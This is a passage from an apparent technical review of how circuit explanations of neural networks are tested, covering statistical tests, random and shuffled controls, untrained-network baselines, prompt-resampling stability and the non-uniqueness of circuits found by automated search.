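| Circuits for other tasks | The circuit consists of parts that every task needs |
| Random disturbances of the same size | Any equally large change at that point in the network would do as much harm |
| The same analysis of untrained networks | The method finds a structure whether or not training produced one |
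| The same analysis of other prompts | The score, or the circuit itself, depends on which prompts the researcher happened to use |

### Five tests of six circuits

Shi and colleagues turned their criteria for a circuit into five statistical tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, which they reject only when the data would be less than 5% likely if the hypothesis were true.

They tested six circuits. Two of them, X-Proportion and a program that reverses its input, are known to be correct because the Tracr compiler built them into their models. The other four come from trained models: the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit, an induction circuit in a two-layer model, and one for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. In that task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should continue with a number above 73.

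| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the circuit must | Circuits that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Avoid rejection | Both compiled circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the model's scores are statistically independent of its normal scores | Avoid rejection | Both compiled circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing 90% of irrelevant edges | Avoid rejection | Both compiled circuits, induction, possibly docstring |
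| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Cause rejection | All four from trained models, against random circuits of varying size |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating at most 90% of random circuits | Cause rejection | All four or three of the four, depending on the random circuits |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the full model, which should be about half the time if the two are equivalent. The induction circuit did better on 3% of prompts, the greater-than circuit on 7%, the docstring circuit on 10% and the IOI circuit on 24%. The compiled circuits match their models exactly, so neither ever does better and the test can't be run. Shi and colleagues count them as passing.

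The p-value for independence was 0.669 for the induction circuit, 0.01 for the IOI and docstring circuits, and zero to three decimal places for the greater-than circuit. A tick in the paper must mean that a circuit passed the test, although a caption says it means the null hypothesis was rejected. The induction circuit has a tick for independence, and its p-value is far too high for a rejection.

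The minimality test requires an estimate of how much removing an irrelevant edge changes a circuit's score. Shi and colleagues estimated this by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the new edges, and recording how much the score changed. They repeated this 10,000 times for the IOI and greater-than circuits and 1,000 times for the others. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than removing most of the added edges does. The paper reports inconsistent results for the docstring circuit, which passes the test in the main text but fails it in an appendix.

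The test removes one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, so it would wrongly classify both paths as redundant in the A OR B example, where either path is enough on its own. Shi and colleagues avoided this mistake in a further experiment by removing edges cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's without making either circuit noticeably less faithful. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which they attribute to components such as the Negative Name Mover Heads.

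### When a pass is only a failure to reject

In the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. The 5% threshold therefore limits how often an ideal circuit fails. The severity of the tests depends on how often a bad circuit passes, which the threshold does not limit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this error rate for equivalence or independence, and they do not report it for minimality.

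A bad circuit can pass because the researcher used too few prompts. Suppose a circuit beats the full model on 2 prompts out of 10. Under the equivalence test, a result at least this lopsided has a probability of up to 18% if the null hypothesis is true, so the circuit passes. If it beats the model on 20 prompts out of 100, the probability is far below 0.1% and the circuit fails. The induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because its dataset contains only 40 text sequences. Its measured dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimal places as for the IOI and docstring circuits, which failed, although the statistic is not strictly comparable between tasks.

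Some bad circuits would pass even with unlimited data. The equivalence test counts wins and ignores margins, so a circuit can pass by being far too confident on half the prompts and far too unsure on the rest. The independence test can go wrong in the A OR B example. Suppose a researcher claims that {A} is the circuit. When A is ablated, B still gives the right answer on every input, as the full model does. Both scores are constant and therefore statistically independent, so the null hypothesis is true and the claim should pass, even though ablating A made no difference.

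The minimality test becomes more lenient as circuits grow. Shi and colleagues divide the 5% threshold by the number of edges tested, a standard precaution against false rejections. In this test, a rejection marks an edge as unnecessary, so identifying an unnecessary edge takes stronger evidence in a large circuit than in a small one.

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the minimality and independence tests. A researcher could find out how often wrong circuits also pass by deleting or swapping a few edges in a compiled circuit and counting how many of the damaged versions still pass.

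### Random circuits

For sufficiency and partial necessity, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is not much better than a random one, so a circuit needs positive evidence to pass. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, building each one by adding random paths from the input to the output until it had enough edges. At their thresholds, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them.

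The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than even random circuits containing 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds because even very large random circuits usually lack something important. If a behaviour depends on 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, it keeps all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Beating random circuits shows that the choice of edges matters, but a wrong circuit produced by a careful search could beat them too.

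Random circuits also allow a more informative check of whether a behaviour depends only on the proposed circuit. If it does, a random circuit should perform as well as the proposed one only when it contains the whole of it. Shi and colleagues compared the probability that a random circuit performs as well with the probability that it contains the whole proposed circuit, and found that both rose in broadly similar ways as the random circuits got larger. The match was better for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit, although the two had similar faithfulness.

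The test for partial necessity compares the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from outside the circuit being tested, but the docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model.

They then made the random circuits larger, expecting that ablating enough of the model would eventually do more damage than ablating the proposed circuit. For IOI and greater-than, it never did, even when they ablated the entire model. This happened when they resampled activations from matched corrupted prompts but not with zero ablation, where larger random circuits did steadily more damage relative to the proposed circuit.

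Resampling the whole model amounts to running it on the corrupted prompt, which for IOI contains three unrelated names and so provides little basis for preferring either "Mary" or "John". Resampling only the circuit leaves the other components with a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, and this mixture evidently moved the score further from normal than losing all the relevant information would have. A circuit can therefore pass the test partly because of how its removal interacts with the replacement values. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

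### Circuits for other tasks

A circuit can outperform every random circuit and still contain little that is specific to its task. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by ablating other tasks' circuits.

They studied five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. On each of 1,000 prompts, they estimated the effect of patching every component and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components that were in the top 10% on at least half the prompts. They then set these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They ran the experiment with each of two fast methods for estimating patching effects, EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated it with individual MLP neurons instead of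 whole components.

The first control was a random set of components from outside the circuit, with as many heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. Ablating the circuit usually did more damage than ablating this set, though not for Boolean logic, where the difference was small.

The matching matters because MLP blocks are few and have large effects, but it can't have been exact for the two Gemma models. Each model has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the components in their circuits. A circuit with 20 components would include about 19 MLP blocks, leaving only seven for a control that needs 19. Ablating a control with fewer MLP blocks would probably do less damage, making the circuit look more important than it is.

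The second control doesn't have this problem. For each task, Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated the task's own circuit, then subtracted the average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. They call the difference the specificity gap. The table also shows how much of the circuit for a single prompt belongs to the circuit for the whole task.

| Unit | Estimate | Specificity gap, in percentage points | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit |
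| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Components | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

Ablating another task's component-level circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Switching to mean ablation hardly changed this result, as accuracy losses under the two types of ablation had a correlation of 0.97. Neuron-level circuits were much more task-specific, but the neurons that recurred across prompts made up only a small part of those the method selected on any one prompt.

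A small specificity gap may mean either that the tasks share machinery or that the ablation damages the model so badly that it can't do any task. To investigate, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared components and components unique to one circuit. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components unique to one task's circuit generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. For addition, however, ablating the unique components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The addition result suggests that the method can detect a task-specific circuit, but it generally didn't find one for the other tasks.

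In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the three heads sent most of its attention to the marker that begins every text. The other two attended to relevant words whatever the task.

The size of the units explains part of the overlap. If two circuits each contain 19 of a model's 26 MLP blocks, they must share at least 12. This makes the overlap weak evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm, but it doesn't restore the claim that each circuit is specific to its task. Earlier researchers had inferred a shared algorithm after finding that IOI and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their heads in GPT-2 Medium. Li and Subramani found overlap between tasks as different as addition and science questions, where a shared algorithm is much less plausible.

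### A specific effect without a specific function

The neuron circuits did well on specificity, but this does not show that the neurons have functions specific to those tasks. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated the difference in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using a simulated microprocessor whose design is fully known. They studied it as a neuroscientist might study a brain, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether the processor could still boot each of several video games.

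Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Removing some of the rest stopped just one game. These transistors carry out simple functions, such as those of an adder, that are not specific to any game. By the usual logic of such experiments, they would still count as responsible for the game that stopped. The paper suggests that this logic could lead to the finding that there might be a "Donkey Kong transistor", which it calls "grossly misleading".

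If Donkey Kong is the only game that depends on some part of an adder during the test, removing that part will stop only Donkey Kong. Testing more games might reveal others that need it. Similarly, a neural circuit that affects addition but not the other five tasks may do something that many untested tasks require. A specificity test can show that a circuit is general, but it can show that a circuit is specific only relative to the tasks tested.

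Some of the 1,565 transistors that showed no effect may be unused, but others may matter only for behaviour that the researchers didn't measure, such as what happens after the game has started.

### Disturbances of the same size

Ablating a component also disturbs the residual stream, and some points in a network may be sensitive to any disturbance. A random set of components is an imperfect control for this because ablating it disturbs the stream in different places and by different amounts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a control that disturbs the stream in the same place and by the same amount.

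In MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, mean ablation of a block adds x̄ − x to the residual stream, where x is the block's output and x̄ is its average output. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, so (3, 0, −1) might become (−1, 3, 0). This disturbance is equally large but no longer related to what the block computed. If both reduce the model's performance equally, the reduction is no evidence that the block's content mattered.

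In the smallest version of MambaVision, ablating a single block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points on 50,000 images. The shuffled disturbances lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the difference was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. The position of the disturbance mattered much more. Ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.58 points and ablating another lowered it by 0.08, although the two ablations were about equally large relative to the stream.

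Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two attention-only classifiers to check that it could detect content. In one of them, DeiT-Small, ablating a single layer did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled disturbance. But in the first layer, the shuffled disturbance did far more damage, at 10.1 points against 1.4. Shuffling may do extra damage because it can put large values where the network normally has small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore tried a second control, which leaves each number in place but flips some of the signs, and the MambaVision result still held.

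MambaVision's blocks evidently still carry useful content, which the other blocks can replace when only one is missing. Removing a single block does so little damage that the difference between ablation and control can't be large. Relative to that damage, the effect of content on accuracy was about as large as in the other attention-only classifier, Swin-T, though much smaller than in DeiT-Small. Ablating all six attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the individual losses. The control lowered accuracy by only 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia shuffled the disturbances in the same way within each stage of the network so that they still added up across blocks.

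They also found that a single random control can be misleading. For one block in Swin-T, ablation looked 1.65 points worse than the control when they used one shuffle, but only 0.32 points worse when they averaged the control over ten shuffles.

A researcher could apply this control to the IOI circuit by shuffling the change that mean ablation makes to head 9.9's output. If the shuffled change lowered the logit difference just as much, she couldn't attribute the drop to what the head had copied.

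### Untrained networks

All of these controls use the trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the whole analysis on networks with random weights, which can't contain the mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions when they didn't correct for the number of places in the brain they had tested.

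Suppose the analysis gives a score T on the trained network, and the researcher repeats it on B randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough to fall below the usual 5% threshold. Because the researcher repeats every step of the analysis on each network, including any search, this control also accounts for a flexible search's ability to find an apparent circuit in any network.

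The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions. The probes on random networks did well because much of the information was already present in the words and was preserved through the random layers.

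The paper does not run this test on circuits. A random network has not been trained to favor "Mary" over "John", so its logit difference is close to zero, and the percentage of that difference that a circuit recovers would be meaningless. A researcher could instead measure how closely a circuit reproduces the random network's full output. If small circuits did this as well in random networks as in trained ones, their faithfulness would reflect the architecture or the search rather than anything the model had learned.

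The paper acknowledges that a network with entirely random weights is also easy to beat, and suggests more demanding alternatives, such as randomising only one block or using a partly trained version of the model. A partly trained model that can't yet do IOI but already handles names and grammar would be a particularly useful control for the IOI circuit.

### Variation between prompts

A circuit that beats all these controls on one set of prompts may not do so on another. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they used a fast gradient-based estimate instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

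Averages can be reliable even when results vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But a circuit search uses each average to decide whether to keep or drop an edge, and a small error can reverse that decision for any edge near the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from their original prompts, allowing repeats (bootstrapping), and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in at least one. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that overlap share about 72 edges. The overlap rose to 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

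Reusing the old prompts gave less stable circuits than generating new ones, probably in part because a bootstrapped dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts. Repeats replace the rest, so it works like a smaller dataset. Some of the circuits in the study were also poor. When Méloux and colleagues varied the search settings for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, and few researchers would have proposed one as an explanation.

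As a provisional standard, they suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrapped datasets. Two circuits with 100 edges each have an overlap of 0.8 when they share about 89 edges. The check can reveal that a circuit depends on which examples happened to be sampled, but not that the search makes the same error every time, such as one caused by lenient corrupted prompts.

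### Confidence intervals for researchers who keep checking

A researcher with a fixed circuit still has to estimate its score from a limited number of prompts. If the score on each prompt lies between 0 and 1, and she decides in advance to use n prompts, a standard 95% confidence interval extends

√(log(2 / 0.05) / 2n)

on either side of the average. With 2,000 prompts, that is 0.03.

The guarantee fails if the researcher checks the result after every hundred prompts and stops when she likes it, because each check is another chance to get a favourable interval by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences to avoid this problem. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of prompts, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check as often as she likes and stop at any time.

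The simplest version gives a wide interval, which extends 0.07 on either side after 2,000 prompts instead of 0.03. A better version uses an imaginary gambler for each possible value of the true average. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether each new score will fall above or below that value. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The researcher can discard any value whose gambler reaches $20. When scores vary little from prompt to prompt, gamblers who bet against a wrong value reach $20 quickly, so the interval shrinks quickly too. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it extended about 0.005 on either side after 2,000 prompts.

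Asiaee also covers the case where a researcher tests many circuits and reports the best. That circuit's score will tend to be too high, since the best of many noisy estimates is usually partly due to luck. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% error among all the circuits tested, which widens every interval.

These methods address errors of estimation, but a precise estimate can still come from a test weak enough for randomly chosen units to pass. In one experiment, Asiaee compressed an image classifier by keeping a random 256 of the 512 units in a layer. He then ran trials in which he swapped each unit's value with a probability of 10%. After only 249 trials, the compressed network was correctly certified to agree with the original at least 90% of the time under these swaps. When he raised the probability to 50%, no compressed network reached 90% agreement, however he had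 chosen the units.

The IOI results have a similar weakness. Asiaee restored the clean outputs of five circuits, of 3 to 13 heads each, in runs on corrupted prompts. All five recovered 96% to 97% of the clean behaviour, and each was certified to recover at least 90% within 118 prompts. The score was capped at 100%, so it could not show whether a circuit overshot. The smallest circuit contained only the three Name Mover Heads, whose stored clean outputs already include the effect of the S-Inhibition Heads that the circuit leaves out.

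## Checking whether the search could have produced a wrong circuit that passes

Most new circuits come from automated searches, which compare many subgraphs and keep one that scores well. If a researcher then reports the circuit's score on the prompts used in the search, she is testing the hypothesis on the same data she used to choose it. The circuit was very unlikely to fail that test, so passing is weak evidence that the model uses it.

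GPT-2 small's more detailed graph has 32,491 edges, so the number of subgraphs a search could select has 9,781 digits. The selected circuit may work only on the prompts used to find it, and testing it on new prompts of the same kind will then reveal the problem. But those prompts won't reveal the problem if the circuit passes because of the replacement values or a shortcut that works on every prompt in the template.

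### How the searches choose edges

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search researchers had done by hand. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge and keeps it removed while testing the rest. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

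Each decision depends on earlier cuts, so the order matters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that ACDC found different circuits on IOI when it visited the heads within each layer in different orders, which should be irrelevant because the heads' numbering is arbitrary. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

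Attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of patching every edge at once:

effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how fast the score changes as the activation changes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) turns this into a search by ranking the edges by the size of their estimated effect and keeping the top k. The method can't use KL divergence, which is at its minimum when nothing is ablated. The gradient there is zero, so every edge would seem to have no effect. Later versions average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted values (integrated gradients), which makes the estimate more accurate.

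A learned mask gives every edge or component a number between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept). Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the behaviour while keeping less of the network. The researcher then rounds each number to 0 or 1.

A circuit's score is weaker evidence for the circuit if the search used that score to find it. Attribution patching never runs its chosen edges together, so the finished circuit's score is a partly independent test, unless the researcher used it to choose k, the number of edges to keep. ACDC checks the joint score each time it tries removing an edge, and learned masks optimise it directly. Conmy and colleagues found some evidence that this matters when they ran their searches on "reset" networks, which lacked the trained ability to continue repeated text. All the methods did better on the trained network, but a method that ranks heads by importance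 also made some progress on the reset one, as did learned masks, especially with zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

A search also misses components that don't improve its score. When ACDC used the logit difference for IOI, it missed the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower that difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

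### A circuit for a task the model doesn't do

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses learned masks to extract small circuits from models whose weights are mostly zero. A researcher who replicated the work on three tasks found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary models, and that the circuits looked interpretable. But several further checks suggested that the circuits misrepresented the models.

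One task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he", depending on the name. The researcher replaced it with a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet the search found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time. That circuit had about 30 nodes (single entries of activation vectors), while the real task needed about 10 for a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, and it suggests using nonsense tasks as a control. If they need 30 nodes, a 10-node circuit is better evidence of a real mechanism than a 30-node circuit.

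Some parts also changed their roles after pruning. In one pronoun circuit, the search had removed the queries and keys of the only attention head, so the head attended equally to every token. It could still pick out the name because its remaining values responded strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. In the original model, that head attends strongly to the name. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the original model did not. A researcher who studied these nodes only in the pruned model would have described computations that the original doesn't perform. Comparing each node's activations before and after pruning is an easy way to expose this error.

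The clearest failure came from a simplified version of IOI. After a phrase such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should choose "him", to match the first name. Every prompt in the search paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying mainly on the second rule.

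The researcher ran the search 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. These circuits implemented the wrong rule, and testing them on held-out opposite-gender prompts would not have revealed it.

Layer normalisation partly explains this. It amplifies whatever signal remains after pruning, as it does after an ablation, so a faint signal can determine the answer. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its values in the original model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

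These failures don't show that the published weight-sparse circuits are wrong. The original work replaced pruned activations with their means, while the replication used zeros because that gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that means might have been more faithful, though the circuit for the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The researcher concluded that the pruning method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

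### Ablating only part of the complement

One commenter on the replication had seen similar problems when pruning other kinds of graph, and attributed them to ablating everything outside the circuit at once. A search can then find a set of omissions whose effects cancel out.

Suppose three components contribute +3, +4 and −4 to a logit difference of 3, and a researcher claims that the first component is the whole circuit.

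| Ablated | Logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 |
| Both of the others | 3 |
| Only the +4 component | −1 |
| Only the −4 component | 7 |

The usual test ablates both components outside the circuit, and the circuit scores 100%. The commenter proposed instead ablating random subsets of the outside components, or subsets an adversary chooses to do the most damage. If the outside components really are irrelevant, ablating any subset of them should make no difference. In this example, a test that ablates each outside component with a probability of one half would show that the claim is false half the time on a single try, and almost always within ten tries.

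An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on individual prompts, so the commenter's team restricts it to one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts. The team uses this scheme to train a different method, which decomposes a network's weights. The commenter did not try the scheme on the weight-sparse circuits.

### How many circuits pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the circuits that pass in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subgraph by itself, and 85 gave the right answer every time. On average, each of these had 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, because the same activations can fit more than one gate.

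Starting from an algorithm didn't identify a single explanation either. The researchers tested two different ways of computing XOR, and both matched parts of the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, for a total of 159 matches.

The figure of 85 may exaggerate the variety, since a circuit with an idle neuron added counts as another circuit. But the median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

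*All Circuits Lead to Rome* extends the question to language models. The researchers learned a mask to find a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Each circuit chose the right name every time when all edges outside it were set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

Across 20 such searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Twenty random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and a circuit of only those 11 edges gave the right name more than 90% of the time, yet the paper treats them as negligible.

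Three of the 11 edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a single route from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. This is a strange circuit for IOI, because head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally lower the logit of the right answer. The circuit probably works by counting names. With nothing feeding the head's queries and keys, its attention can't depend on the input, so it averages over all positions and lowers the logit of every name in the prompt. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the logit of "John" falls further. If this is right, the three edges solve most of the task without the mechanism that Wang and colleagues described.

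The paper also proves that alternatives must exist under certain assumptions. If edges contribute to the output approximately additively, different sets of edges can have almost the same total. For example, 20 edges have 1,048,576 subsets. If each edge contributes between −1 and +1, every total lies between −20 and 20. There are only 4,001 possible totals to two decimal places, an average of 262 subsets per total. The proof uses vectors rather than single numbers, and it assumes that the model scores the right answer higher than the others by some margin, so that small differences don't change the prediction.

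This argument is about which subgraphs give the right output, and it doesn't show that the model uses all of them. That makes it more worrying for someone testing circuits, because it implies that a good score alone can't identify the subgraph the model relies on.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested small groups of neurons in three pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from when the model was asked only the first step, who the main character is (Simba). This made the model prefer the first-step answer on 28 of 32 questions, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

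Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the *Lion King* answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was less confident. It happened on 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 and on 4 of the 13 with a larger margin, though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. When the margin was small, some of these subsets may have worked only because the model was already close to changing its answer.

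### What non-uniqueness refutes

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that the circuits are meaningful and causally relevant, but that none of them should count as *the* mechanism for its task. It also argues that, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation, these circuits are already active when the model runs normally.

If the second circuit were an independent working mechanism, the model should still be able to do the task after the first IOI circuit is removed, because the removal leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, along with most of the rest of the network. But the paper reports that the model's accuracy after the removal was 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when everything else is set to zero. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the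 task, which partly explains the low accuracy.

Other researchers think much of the variety comes from the search. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) responds to the finding by Méloux and colleagues that resampling the prompts changes the circuit. It introduces CEAP, a more principled way to estimate each edge's effect. The circuits CEAP found overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients and were about as faithful. The paper also reports that different prompt templates activate different circuits, so a search over a mixture of templates may blend several mechanisms. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a simpler filter that resamples the prompts and drops edges whose estimated effect keeps changing sign.

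*All Circuits Lead to Rome* itself offers some support for this view. With the three core edges banned, a search on all IOI prompts together found no circuit above 80% accuracy, but separate searches on the two orders in which the names can appear found sparse circuits that did well. A stricter score also made the circuits overlap more. With another mask-learning method, the two least similar IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the search rewarded only the right answer, and 0.34 when the circuits had to match the model's whole output. The paper attributes the increase to edges that preserve the rest of the output and aren't specific to the task.

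Two circuits with different edges can still carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest for copying. The toy-network results are more damaging, because incompatible algorithms passed the same test with perfect scores in the XOR network. At least for that network, the test can't establish which algorithm the network uses. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, and they point out that classical mechanics has equivalent formulations that posit different things. That reply works for someone who wants to edit a model, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know how the model will behave on untested inputs, since the two pronoun rules agreed on every prompt in the search and disagreed elsewhere.

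Finding a second set of heads that can produce the behaviour does not necessarily refute a claim about the first. If the first set matters, or can produce the behaviour by itself under a stated ablation, that remains true. The claim that only the first set produces the behaviour is false if another set also produces it when the model runs normally. A claim about what the heads compute needs evidence that rival explanations of the computation fail.

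### New prompts and worst cases

The most basic remedy is to test the circuit on prompts not used in the search. Conmy and colleagues scored their induction circuits this way, and Bayat Makou and colleagues chose their threshold on one set of prompts and scored the circuits on another. Mueller and colleagues go further by withholding their benchmark's private test set from the people who submit circuits. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test data.

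Testing on new prompts won't expose a fault in the ablation. In a separate experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons because setting them to zero affected the model's answers to questions about capital cities. Zeroing the group lowered the model's margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On 10 new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular city.

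Another approach is to look for the prompts on which the circuit does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits, each on all one million pairings of 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts. For each pair, it resampled the edges outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
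| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

On the ten worst pairs for greater-than, the circuit's top answer still matched the model's. The docstring circuit did much worse. Seven of its ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually predicted "file" even though the clean prompt never mentioned it. Information about the answer evidently reached the output through edges that the circuit leaves out.

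For IOI, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this, because they include only six different clean prompts, three of which are about a basketball. In all ten pairs, the right answer is also a typically female name, while the names in the corrupted prompt are typically male, so the circuit may be missing something about gender.

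These tests are harsher than those the circuits originally passed. The corrupted prompt could differ in its object and place as well as its names. The researchers defend this by arguing that the proposed IOI algorithm uses neither the object nor the place. KL divergence also penalises a circuit for outputting "them", as the IOI circuit did on the worst pair, although Wang and colleagues only claimed to explain the choice between two names. When the researchers matched the objects and places, average performance improved but severe failures remained. The worst IOI pair was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and on the worst prompts the circuit confidently repeated the subject's name or took a name from the corrupted prompt.

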